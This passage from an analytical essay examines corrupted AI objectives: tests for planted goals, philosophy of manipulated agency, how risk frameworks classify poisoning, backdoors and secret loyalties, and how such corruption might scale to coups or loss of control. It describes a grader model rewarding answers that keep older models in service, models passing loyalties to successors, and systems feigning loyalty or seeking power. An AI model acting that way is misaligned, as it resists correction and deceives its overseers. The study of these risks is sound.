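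Ward and colleagues also propose a version that relies on behaviour alone, which is useful because nobody can look up a language model's utility function. The tester guarantees the outcome the system is suspected of pursuing and sees whether the system then acts differently. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained a player to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the player, it still went on to the right-hand end, so it had not been going there to collect the coin. A player trained with coins in many places did change course.

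They tried the same approach on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It no longer hinted when the user mentioned a banana at the outset, but it still did when the user mentioned an apple.

The equivalent for the Northgate assistant would be to tell it that Northgate has already won. A backdoored assistant would still recommend the firm whenever the code appeared, but an assistant with a planted goal would no longer have a reason to.

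Another of their trials shows how such a test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that naming the explosive shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than establish that the user could already make C-4. Telling a corrupted assistant that Northgate has won could likewise alert it that somebody is investigating.

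Under both definitions, it doesn't matter where the agent's goals came from. If the planner scores its options by how much they contribute to Northgate's success, it intends that success, no matter who wrote the scoring rule.

### Implanted motives

Many people would object that a goal somebody else planted cannot be the model's own. Philosophers have debated a similar objection about people for decades, usually to work out whether people are responsible for what they do. It is an objection to compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future.

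*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) sets out the four cases in Derk Pereboom's version. In each, Professor Plum decides for selfish reasons to kill Ms White.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum begins to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that he will therefore decide to kill.
2. Neuroscientists create Plum and program him in advance to reason selfishly much of the time.
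3. Plum's family and community train him rigorously to reason in that way.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

Pereboom's first premise is that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. His second is that no difference between any case and the next could be a principled reason for him to become responsible. Together, these premises imply that he is not responsible in Case 4, which resembles everyone's situation if determinism is true.

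*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) retells examples from Alfred Mele that bring out the importance of a person's past. Chuck enjoys killing people, and as a young man he deliberately trained himself to be wholehearted about cruelty. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists replace her values with Chuck's while she sleeps. She is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George, sees no good reason not to, and does it that afternoon. Mele holds that Chuck is responsible for his killing and Sally is not, although they now have the same values. In another example, a goddess creates an embryo, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie who, thirty years later, will do exactly what she wants.

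Compatibilists have two main replies. Hard-liners reject Pereboom's first premise and hold that a manipulated person can be responsible. Harry Frankfurt thought that how freely people act does not depend on how they came to have their motives. Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument. He argues that an open-minded person should start out undecided about whether the ordinary Plum of Case 4 is responsible and, if the cases are alike, should end up undecided about Case 1 as well. Soft-liners reject the second premise. Some hold that the manipulator's role makes the difference, while others point out that the psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to control her own mind. The bypassing reply is hard to apply to Ernie, who had no abilities to bypass when the goddess did her work. Natalie's case is a problem for the manipulator reply, because a freak electromagnetic storm changed her values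 exactly as the psychologists changed Sally's.

These people have close counterparts among corrupted models. A disloyal employee who alters a nearly finished model does roughly what the psychologists did to Sally. The destructive developer is more like Ernie's goddess. The sign error is like Natalie's storm, since neither involves a manipulator. A newly trained model also resembles what philosophers call an instant agent, an imaginary being that comes into existence fully formed. Mele discusses whether such a being could be responsible for anything without a history of acting.

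Whichever reply is right, George is still dead. He was in as much danger from Sally that afternoon as he would have been from Chuck, and a neighbour deciding whether to lock the door would not need to know how she acquired her values. Pereboom and most of his critics agree that Plum decides and that he acts on the decision. They disagree about whether he deserves blame. For misalignment, it matters only whether the system acts on an aim that its developer did not intend, so one can classify a model as misaligned without settling any dispute about free will. (The corrupter's guilt does not depend on the model's either. Criminal lawyers use the term "innocent agency" for committing a crime through someone who is not to blame.)

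Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame also doesn't establish whether anything acted. Leaving aside any reduction for the cost of the alternatives, they measure how blameworthy an action is by how much more likely it makes the bad outcome than the alternative would have. Choosing desk A over desk B raises Northgate's chances by 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 for both the planner and the classifier. The two would be equally blameworthy if the classifier's two possible outputs counted as actions it could choose between, but the formula assumes this without showing it.

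Buckareff disputes that Plum acts at all in Case 1, arguing that an agent has to guide an action from beginning to end. Suppose a scientist reads a man's intention to raise his arm and then sends the right signals to his muscles. The arm goes up as the man intended, but whether it does is entirely up to the scientist, so raising it was not the man's action. Buckareff thinks the neuroscientists take over Plum's deliberation in the same way. A device that merely carried out its designer's intentions would have the same effect.

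If Buckareff is right, manipulation can turn an agent into an instrument. The argument covers someone who steers the process as it happens, such as an attacker who sends a corrupted assistant a new instruction at every step. It does not obviously cover an employee who planted a goal months earlier and doesn't know what the model is doing now. The employee's situation is closer to Case 2, which Buckareff leaves to other philosophers. Some of them argue that a manipulated agent merely executes the manipulator's plan. Their argument is plausible for a model that follows a script but less so for the planner, because the employee's plan may not specify which desk to use.

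### The case for calling it a tool

Many writers think it is a mistake to describe present systems as acting or intending. Keshet (2026) makes the argument carefully in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. On this account, moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action and recognise the action as its own. That requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks a language model's outputs are like the thermometer's reading. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word and draws one at random, and randomness is not choice. Writing out intermediate reasoning does not change this, because the model produces it in the same way. Keshet concludes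 that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use the system.

Other papers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) calls the apparent agency of these systems a facade and warns that describing them as agents can obscure how they work. By contrast, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, review the main philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something and argue that language models meet key conditions of each.

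Talk of a model's intentions is also dangerous in practice because it can give companies an excuse. A company whose chatbot harms someone would probably rather discuss the chatbot's intentions than gaps in its own testing. Under Keshet's conclusion, those intentions do not excuse the company.

Keshet's claim that developers do not use sampling during training is out of date, or at least incomplete. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts and training adjusts it according to their scores. This does not affect Keshet's main argument, since the scores still come from outside the model. A larger problem is that the argument concerns responsibility. Keshet could accept every result in the example of the two desks, agree that the planner would switch to desk B, and still deny that the planner is responsible for anything. It is hard to think of an experiment that would refute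 this position, because the position depends on whether anything means something to the model itself.

A more practical version of the tool view is easier to test. On this version, a corrupted model only ever carries out what somebody put into it, and talk of goals adds nothing to a description of its training. Evidence against it would be a model that

- found ways to help its beneficiary that resembled nothing in its training data;
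- switched to another way when a tester blocked the first;
- stopped once the beneficiary was secure, and started again when the beneficiary was in trouble.

The case for agency would be even stronger if researchers found a single internal representation of the beneficiary and could stop all these behaviours at once by suppressing it. If the behaviours turned out to be separate habits, the model could still be regarded as a tool.

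The tool view is probably right for the kind of backdoor that researchers have usually planted. A model that prints gibberish after a trigger is an instrument by any of these standards. GPT-4's pursuit of the word "banana" is modest evidence for the agent view, although a defender of the tool view could fairly reply that a person had just told it to do so.

### When the corrupter is a model

When a model corrupts its successor, we can ask whether it is an agent or an instrument separately from what any human wanted. Suppose a company uses an AI model to grade the answers of a new model in training. The grader gives extra marks to answers that recommend keeping older models in service, and the new model learns to recommend this too, though no engineer asked for this or knew about it.

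The grader might simply have a habit of liking such answers, or it might have given them extra marks in order to change its successor. To find out which, the company could tell the grader that one batch of marks is only for a quality check and will not affect training. If the extra marks continue as before, they are probably a habit, and the grader is like the classifier that keeps choosing desk A. If they appear only when they affect training, the grader passes the causal test. The company could also tell the grader that the new model already favours keeping older models, and see whether the extra marks stop. As with the C-4 instructions, the message might change more than the company intended. A trait might also pass to the new model through text that the grader wrote for another purpose, as in the experiments with number sequences, and then there would be no decision to examine.

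The main argument for calling corrupted training misuse does not apply to the grader. That argument used a saboteur's purpose to explain why Northgate in particular got the contracts, and in the grader's case no person's purpose provides such an explanation. The operator's purpose does not make this misuse either. Chocron and colleagues define intentional harm as harm by an agent that a malicious operator uses to cause or facilitate that harm, as when someone deploys a chatbot to run romance scams. The company deployed its grader to train a good model.

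Someone who still wants to call the case misuse would need a different argument, such as that a human had corrupted the grader earlier. If a disloyal employee had given the grader a secret loyalty, and the grader had passed it on to the new model, the employee's purpose would still explain whom the new model served. That would be a good argument, but the original case does not include those facts.

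The company may well have been reckless to let a model grade its successor without supervision, but it did not use AI to do harm on purpose. Calling its conduct misuse would require a broader definition that covers irresponsible use, and that definition would also have to cover reckless companies whose models had never corrupted anything.

"Misuse" becomes too broad a term if it covers the last possibility, that the grader itself misused the training process. If an AI system could commit misuse, every misaligned model that used software to cause harm would be committing it, and the term would no longer distinguish misuse from misalignment.

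Treating the grader as a tool does not make this a case of misuse either. A tool is misused only if someone uses it badly on purpose, and nobody was using the grader to change the new model's preferences. The change was an accident if the grader is merely an instrument, and misalignment if the grader is an agent, because it then acted on an aim that the company never gave it.

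## How published risk frameworks sort the same cases

Whether the grader's change to its successor was an accident or misalignment depended on whether the grader is an agent, a question that might never come up under other definitions. AI companies, standards bodies and academics have published many ways of sorting AI risks. A poisoned model is misaligned under one of them, but evidence of malicious use or an "integrity violation" under others. These groups agree about most of the facts, but they sorted the risks for different purposes.

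### Whom the developer must guard against

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for building advanced AI safely, considers systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It divides the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, mainly according to who, if anyone, has bad intentions, and explains these categories by the defences they call for. A developer can defend against hostile users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, vetting customers and stopping thieves from copying the model. If the model itself is hostile, the developer can try to train it better, and can also limit its access and monitor it like an untrustworthy employee.

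One published framework defines misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. It defines "uses" broadly and explicitly includes modifying the system.

Misalignment occurs when a system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developers". Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" so broadly that the system need not be scheming. Its behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, which means that it must be present in the system or in its training. The system need not be able to state the reason, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it.

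Their contrasting example is an AI that jokes about death to someone at a funeral. Nobody had told the AI about the funeral, so the cause of the harm was outside the AI, and the joke was only a mistake.

Intrinsic reasons include incorrect training inputs, such as wrong data or a wrong reward function. Most corrupted objectives therefore count as misalignment, regardless of who corrupted them.

Suppose the outside poisoner has taught a model to run a malicious command whenever it sees a certain phrase. The model runs the command because training linked it to the phrase, a link the designers would not endorse. Unlike the AI at the funeral, the model has the information it needs to predict the result, because it can see the phrase. The model is therefore misaligned. The poisoner was not a user when planting the documents. If they later type the phrase to set off an attack, they become a user,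 and the attack is also misuse.

The sign error is also misalignment, because the reward function was wrong. It does not belong under "mistakes", because that category covers mistakes made by the AI. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The model that corrupts its successor also causes misalignment, because the successor has learned from data or feedback that the designers would not endorse.

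The criminal fine-tuner is a case of misuse, because a user modifies a system to cause harm. Read literally, the definition of misalignment also covers the resulting model, since the original designers would not endorse its reasons for helping with fraud. Shah and colleagues expect such overlaps and describe their areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it steal a copy of itself. In mixed cases, they recommend combining the defences from each area.

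The destructive developer falls outside all four areas. Misuse and misalignment require harm that the developer does not want, and mistakes require consequences that the developer did not intend, but this developer wants the harm. Structural risks are harms that no human or AI intends and that changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented, whereas changing this developer's behaviour would have prevented the harm. The omission is understandable in a company's plan for its own models, but anyone who treats the four areas as a complete list of AI dangers will miss what is perhaps the most deliberate of the six cases.

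This case also complicates Shah and colleagues' claim that examining a model is enough to assess misalignment, at least for specific inputs, while misuse depends on the wider context. A saboteur and a destructive developer can produce identical models. Yet by the definition, only the saboteur's model is misaligned, because the destructive developer endorses what the model does. An examiner must therefore also know what the designers wanted, which is usually obvious but is not a property of the model.

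### The victim's point of view

Shah and colleagues say their definition of misuse is similar to the definition of malicious use in the 2018 Oxford report by Brundage and colleagues, but the two are less similar when applied to corrupted objectives. Brundage and colleagues include anyone who deploys or compromises an AI system to undermine somebody's security. They judge harm "from the victim's point of view" and do not require the act to go against a developer's wishes.

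Under this framework, the destructive developer is a clear case of malicious use. So is the outside poisoner, who compromises a system even without ever using it. The framework's first examples of threats to digital security include criminals who train machines to hack or deceive people, a close match for the criminal fine-tuner.

The disloyal employee is harder to classify, because the definition depends on the employee's aim. Someone who makes a model secretly loyal to the organisers of a coup is plainly trying to undermine other people's security. Someone who makes a purchasing assistant favour Northgate may only want Northgate to win contracts, which is dishonest but hard to call an attack on the security of rival suppliers.

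The sign error is not malicious use, because nobody intended harm. The model that corrupts its successor is not malicious use either, unless a model counts as an "individual". In any case, Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed in 2018 or was plausible within five years.

They also use "misuse" more broadly than "malicious use", and describe algorithmic bias as an unintentional form of misuse. Shah and colleagues give a lending program that unfairly rejects applicants from minority groups as an example of misalignment. The same program could therefore count as misuse under one document and misalignment under the other, even if everybody agreed about how it worked and what its makers wanted.

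### How the danger got in

Yampolskiy's table sorts dangerous systems by how and when they became dangerous. Several of the six cases appear in the paper almost unchanged. In its examples, anyone with the necessary access, from a programmer to a janitor, might sabotage software before its release. Somebody might also deliberately supply unsafe training data, or design a system to be evil from the start. All of these count as "on purpose, before deployment", so the outside poisoner, the disloyal employee and the destructive developer share a category, even though the developer is the victim in the first two cases and the culprit in the third. Bugs in the source code, like the sign error, come under "by mistake, before deployment".

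This approach separates causes that might have identical effects. A hacker who reverses a sign in a finished system acts on purpose after deployment, while a programmer who mistypes it makes a mistake before deployment. Yampolskiy also mentions that cosmic rays occasionally flip single bits in computer hardware. Since computers usually store the sign of a number in one bit, a cosmic ray could make the same change, which would be an environmental cause after deployment. An investigator would want to know which of these had happened, though it might not matter to an engineer trying to stop the system from doing more damage.

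The model that corrupts its successor does not fit the scheme easily. The category "independently" covers modifications that originate in the system itself, and Yampolskiy mostly has in mind an AI that repeatedly improves itself. If the old and new models are stages of one self-improving system, the case belongs there. If they are separate systems, the cause is external to the new model, and the case counts as "on purpose" if the old model meant to do it, because the definition does not limit that category to humans.

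*The AI risk repository* makes this easier by recording separately who caused a risk and whether they intended it. Its causal taxonomy has three variables:

- entity: a human, an AI or something else
- intent: whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal
- timing: before or after deployment

The model that corrupts its successor can be classed as an AI cause acting before the new model is deployed. The corruption is intentional if it was the expected result of the model's goal, and unintentional otherwise. Human causes include poor choices of training data and malicious design, so the outside poisoner, the disloyal employee and the destructive developer all count as humans acting intentionally before deployment. The sign error also has a human cause, but an unintentional one.

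The repository's team concedes that many risks come from interactions between people and AI, which its human and AI labels simplify. The labels can also depend on how precisely a writer describes a risk, because the team coded each risk as the original writer presented it, without guessing at intentions. One entry covers the risk that the complex software used to build language models could threaten the finished model. The team put its cause under "other", because either a human or an AI might exploit that software. If the original description had mentioned a saboteur, the team would presumably have labelled the cause human.

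The repository also gives a rough idea of how much attention these cases have received. In an edition that covered 65 documents, deliberate human acts after deployment accounted for 18% of the risks. Deliberate human acts before deployment, which include those of the outside poisoner, the disloyal employee and the destructive developer, accounted for 2%. The coders found no risk that arises only before deployment in Critch and Russell's 2023 framework, but found some in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Hendrycks and colleagues published the same year. The percentages measure how often writers describe a risk, not how likely it is, and some descriptions of sabotage may be in the "other" categories.

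A second taxonomy in the repository sorts risks by type of hazard or harm. The outside poisoner fits its subdomain for attacks on AI systems, which includes manipulating a system to make it behave unsafely. The criminal fine-tuner fits "malicious actors and misuse", which includes fraud and cyberattacks. AI that pursues goals that conflict with its designers' goals comes under "AI system safety, failures and limitations".

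The disloyal employee's model could go under either security or system safety. The system safety description of conflicting goals allows that humans may have introduced them during development, although its examples are accidental failures of training. If a secret loyalty is classified under system safety, the repository lists its cause as human and its effect as an AI pursuing its own goals. The two labels are compatible because an AI can pursue a goal as its own even if a human planted it.

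### What an attacker is after

In the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four objectives for attacks on systems that generate text or images. An attacker may try to disrupt a service, extract private information, make the system serve the attacker's goals instead of its intended ones (an "integrity violation"), or get around restrictions the owner has placed on its use ("misuse enablement").

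An outside poisoner who plants a backdoor by controlling some of the training data commits an integrity violation, though a backdoor that only makes the model print gibberish may be better described as a disruption of service. The disloyal employee's secret loyalty is also an integrity violation. Vassilev and colleagues warn that adversaries who control the training program's source code remain hard to defend against, partly because randomness in training makes the program hard to verify. Their index also lists "misaligned outputs" among the integrity violations, so they treat misalignment as a possible result of an attack.

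The criminal fine-tuner falls under misuse enablement, in a subcategory called fine-tuning circumvention, which means using further training to remove a model's refusals or other safeguards. This sense of "misuse" is narrow because it depends on the owner's restrictions, not on the resulting harm. A criminal who trained an unrestricted model to write scam messages would not be circumventing anything. The destructive developer is not attacking the system either, and fits none of the four objectives.

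The table collects the classifications. An asterisk marks a classification inferred from the definitions. In the other entries, the authors name the case or something very close to it.

| Case | Shah and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Yampolskiy | *The AI risk repository*, by cause | *The AI risk repository*, by harm | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside poisoner | Misalignment; also misuse if the poisoner uses the trigger* | Malicious use | On purpose, before deployment | Human, intentional, before deployment* | Attack on an AI system* | Integrity violation |
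| Criminal fine-tuner | Misuse | Malicious use | On purpose, after deployment* | Human, intentional, after deployment* | Malicious actors and misuse | Misuse enablement |
| Disloyal employee | Misalignment* | Malicious use if the aim is to undermine security* | On purpose, before deployment | Human, intentional, before deployment* | Attack on an AI system, or system safety* | Integrity violation* |
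| Sign error | Misalignment | Outside its scope | By mistake, before deployment | Human, unintentional, before deployment* | System safety* | Outside its scope |
| Destructive developer | None of the four areas* | Malicious use* | On purpose, before deployment | Human, intentional, before deployment* | Malicious actors and misuse* | Outside its scope* |
| Model that corrupts its successor | Misalignment* | Outside its scope* | Independently, or on purpose* | AI, intentional or not, before deployment* | System safety* | Outside its scope unless a model can be an attacker* |

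### When the culprit has left

All of these frameworks treat the criminal fine-tuner as someone who deliberately does wrong with AI, and none treats the sign error that way. They disagree most about the outside poisoner and the disloyal employee, because time passes between the person's act and the model's harmful behaviour. Frameworks that classify these cases by the act attribute them to a malicious person, while those that classify them by the behaviour attribute them to a model doing what its designers never wanted. The criminal fine-tuner is present at both points, so this choice hardly affects how that case is classified.

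The sign error is also easy to classify in this respect, since nobody was malicious at either moment. The destructive developer is hard to classify for a different reason. This developer is malicious throughout, but Shah and colleagues measure harm against the developer's own wishes, so their definitions cannot account for the malice.

Vassilev and colleagues describe several large-scale attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter around 2016. The filter kept learning from new messages, so the attackers sent it millions of emails to make it stop recognising malicious ones. Brundage and colleagues would class this as malicious use, because the attackers compromised an AI system to harm other people. Under Yampolskiy's scheme, it counts as an act done on purpose after deployment.

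By Shah and colleagues' definition, a filter that then let malicious mail through because of training data its designers would not endorse would be misaligned. This sounds odd for a spam filter, especially since their diagram of the four areas explains misalignment with the words "The AI is an adversary", but they were writing about far more capable systems. Their definition is still useful because it draws attention to the fact that arresting the attackers would not repair the filter, and that the repair would be much the same if the bad examples had got in by accident.

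Vassilev and colleagues count the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as the first real-world poisoning attack. Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and in less than 24 hours users had corrupted it so badly that Microsoft took it down. The users who did this deliberately were acting against Microsoft's wishes and supplying bad training data, so the episode is both misuse and misalignment under Shah and colleagues' definitions. Microsoft could have tried to prevent it by restricting what users could do or by changing how Tay learned from them.

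### Whose wishes count as the developer's

Shah and colleagues use "developer", "developers" and "system designers" interchangeably. The distinction matters when people at a company want different things, and the disloyal employee may have designed part of the system. If the employee's wishes counted as the designers' wishes, a designer would endorse the secret loyalty, and it would be doubtful whether the model was misaligned. Any employee who sabotaged a model could then make it aligned by approving of the sabotage. "The developer" must therefore mean the organisation, but an organisation's intentions have to come from somebody in it.

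Economists call a similar difficulty the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) whose aims or information may differ. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies this idea to AI and describes three ways misalignment can arise. The objective given to the system may fail to capture what the principal wants. The principal may be unable to see or check what the system does. Or the system may serve some people's interests at the expense of others, including people it affects who had no part in building it.

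A company with a disloyal employee has delegated tasks to both the employee and the model. The employee's secret edit is an example of moral hazard in economics, in which a principal cannot observe whether an agent's actions serve the principal's interests. The edit gives the model an objective that is faulty from the company's point of view but good from the employee's, so whether the model is aligned depends on which of them it is supposed to be aligned with.

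LaCroix's account can also cover the destructive developer, whose model is aligned with its maker and badly misaligned with its victims. But people's interests conflict, so almost every AI system is misaligned with somebody under this account. LaCroix accepts this and proposes asking whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". These questions are good for deciding whether a system is acceptable, but less useful to a company checking whether somebody has tampered with its model, because a model can be misaligned with many people without any tampering.

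For detecting tampering, it works better to define the developer's intention more narrowly, as what the people entitled to set the training objective decided. A change that an employee hides from them corrupts the objective, but the same change would not if they had knowingly approved it. xAI relied on this kind of distinction when it called the change to Grok's instructions unauthorised.

The rule needs refining for employees with a lot of authority. Suppose the head of training is allowed to approve changes alone and, without bypassing any review process, uses that power to make the model secretly loyal to the head of training. Permission to sign a company's cheques does not include permission to write them to oneself, and the authority to set an objective is limited in the same way. Shah and colleagues' phrase "would not endorse" can be applied to the people who granted the authority.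 If they would have objected once they understood the change, the objective is corrupted even though the head of training had permission to edit it.

The same refinement covers a model that corrupts its successor. The company allowed the older model to grade the new model's answers, so in a sense it authorised every mark, but it would not have endorsed extra marks for answers that recommended keeping older models in service.

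Asking what a company's leaders would endorse doesn't help when all of them are involved. If the chief executive and the board agree to make a model secretly favour them over its customers, nobody with authority inside the company objects. The responsible developer intended the objective, and the model is aligned with that developer. This resembles the destructive developer's case, except that the leaders may want power or money instead of mass harm. Even if nobody disobeyed the developer, customers can still complain that the company deceived them, and the scheme is malicious use under Brundage and colleagues' definition if its aim is to undermine other people's security.

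A system may also have several developers. Vassilev and colleagues note that different organisations often collect the data, train a general model and build applications on it. Suppose a hospital adapts a general model with examples from a contractor, and a criminal has tampered with those examples. The hospital's training objective is corrupted, even though the laboratory that made the general model trained it as intended. The relevant wishes are those of the organisation responsible for the stage where the change occurred.

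This answer makes the criminal fine-tuner's case awkward, because the criminal is responsible for the last stage of training and wants the model to commit fraud. If the criminal counts as the new model's developer, the fraud goes against no developer's wishes, so it is neither misuse nor misalignment by Shah and colleagues' definitions, like the harm from the destructive developer's model. The fraud is misuse only if the criminal is still a user modifying somebody else's system. The dangerous medical advice that the model gives the criminal's friends is misalignment either way, because neither the original developer nor the criminal wanted it.

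## How a corrupted objective could reach existential scale

Romance scams and bad medical advice fall far short of an existential catastrophe, as does nearly everything corrupted training has done so far. OpenAI's reversed reward produced obscene text for one night, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay was online for less than a day. In both cases the damage mostly stopped once somebody noticed it.

A corrupted objective could do existential harm only if several things were true at once. The system would have to be extremely capable and free to act without a person approving each step. It would have to run in many places, or help build models that do. The corruption would have to survive later training. Finally, people would have to understand what had happened too late to reverse it.

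### Where the conditions stand in late 2026

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, sets the capability threshold at AI that matches human experts in AI research. Models are approaching that threshold quickly. METR, which tests advanced models, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put this length at up to 27 hours for public models and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks mostly involve software, but seizing power also takes other skills.

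Models also have more freedom than they did a year ago. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people still supervised the work. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI) without human oversight, because they are still unsure how to align it.

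The same trend gives models influence over their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports the finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance tentatively accounted for 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is shaky because other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, a model that does this much of the work has many chances to corrupt the next one, even though no AI yet designs its successor entirely by itself.

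How well the corruption persists matters more when there are many successors. Further training removes most planted behaviour in some experiments and fails to in others. Suppose each new generation of models has an 80% chance of inheriting a secret loyalty. The chance that five generations in a row inherit it is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If the models work to pass the loyalty on and raise the figure to 99%, the chance becomes 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. Nobody has measured these probabilities for real systems, but the calculation shows why a passive loyalty is much less dangerous than one the model helps to spread.

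Irreversibility is the condition furthest from being met. A developer that discovers tampering in a model it hosts can withdraw it and retrain from an earlier copy. It cannot recall an open model that others have downloaded, but as far as anyone knows, no such model has control over anything that people could not take back. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It adds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research by then.

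Of the six test cases, the disloyal employee and the model that corrupts its successor come closest to meeting the conditions, because both operate where developers build new models. The criminal fine-tuner has a private copy of a model, which does not train successors. The outside poisoner can reach the training data of a major model, but has so far been able to plant only simple behaviour.

### A loyalty that takes power

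Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can stall and workers can strike. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that this check on power disappears if AI systems do all those jobs and obey one person. A head of state could demand such obedience openly, but making the systems secretly loyal would avoid alarming everybody else.

Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely source of secret loyalties. In its main example, a CEO replaces the staff with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the CEO. That generation builds the same loyalty into the one after it. Eventually a military buys robots that run on descendants of these models. The robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. They need not make up the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been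 enough for a coup when they could stop other forces from intervening.

The January 2026 note adds foreign governments, ordinary employees and misaligned AI systems, possibly working together, to the list of suspects. It also explains why automating AI research would be a turning point. At present, an employee who wanted several generations of models to favour Northgate would have to tamper with each one undetected. Once models do nearly all the research, the employee would have to succeed only once. If the loyalty needed a password, one copy of the model could pass it to another.

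Whether this would be an existential catastrophe or just a terrible dictatorship depends on how long the regime lasts and how much of the world it controls. Dictators have usually lost power through death, the defection of their allies or foreign invasion. Reliable AI guards would not defect. Forethought suggests that a ruler could also leave AI systems in place to pursue the ruler's aims far into the future, so death might not end the regime. The argument is weakest on foreign rivals, because it assumes that the coup takes place in a country so far ahead in AI that it can dominate all the others. Forethought thinks very rapid progress could produce such a lead. Without one, the victims could still hope for outside help, and the rest of the world would still have a future of its own.

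There is a small precedent for a model deferring to one person. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a widely used model that systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This favouritism is very far from staging a coup, and the behaviour alone does not show that anyone put it there deliberately.

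### When the corrupter loses control

Someone plotting a coup may believe that an AI system is loyal when it is only pretending. *AI-Enabled Coups* acknowledges that leaders could seize power with such a system's help and later lose that power to the system. An openly disobedient system would be safer in this respect, because few people would try to stage a coup with it.

The corrupter can also lose control of a system that learned exactly the goal it was meant to learn. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match somebody's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching when that person's goals change. Suppose an employee gives a model the goal of making the firm Northgate prosper, which its owner also wants. Ten years later, the owner wants to close the firm and retire. A dynamically aligned model would help the owner close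 it, while one that was only statically aligned would have a reason to stop the owner.

The instrumental convergence thesis links corrupted objectives to existential risk. It holds that some means, such as power and resources, are useful for a very wide range of ends. Stopping one owner's retirement would hardly threaten humanity in itself, but a system with the objective of making Northgate prosper forever would be more likely to achieve it if nobody could switch the system off. If the system were also far more capable than humanity, it could prevent people from doing so.

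Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections to this argument. The first is that extreme power might not serve a goal much better than moderate power does, and seeking it has drawbacks. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that goals without a limit in time or space do benefit from extreme power. The second is that training may produce a system with a bundle of habits rather than one that single-mindedly pursues goals. They reply that any generally intelligent system could plan, and would therefore recognize that power is useful. They claim only that the argument is credible, which seems about right, since there is little evidence from real systems.

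Their point about limits applies to the goals a corrupter plants. A system can finish a goal like "Win this tender", but "Keep Northgate on top" has no end point. Anyone who wants lasting service from the system has to plant an open-ended goal, and seizing power is most useful to a system with that kind of goal.

A company might also lose control gradually, over several generations of models. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, describes the company's concern that rare misalignment could compound once models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". The model that corrupts its successor would speed this up if it acted deliberately. The sign error could also lead to loss of control in a powerful enough system, though no one would have corrupted the objective on purpose.

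### People who want everybody dead

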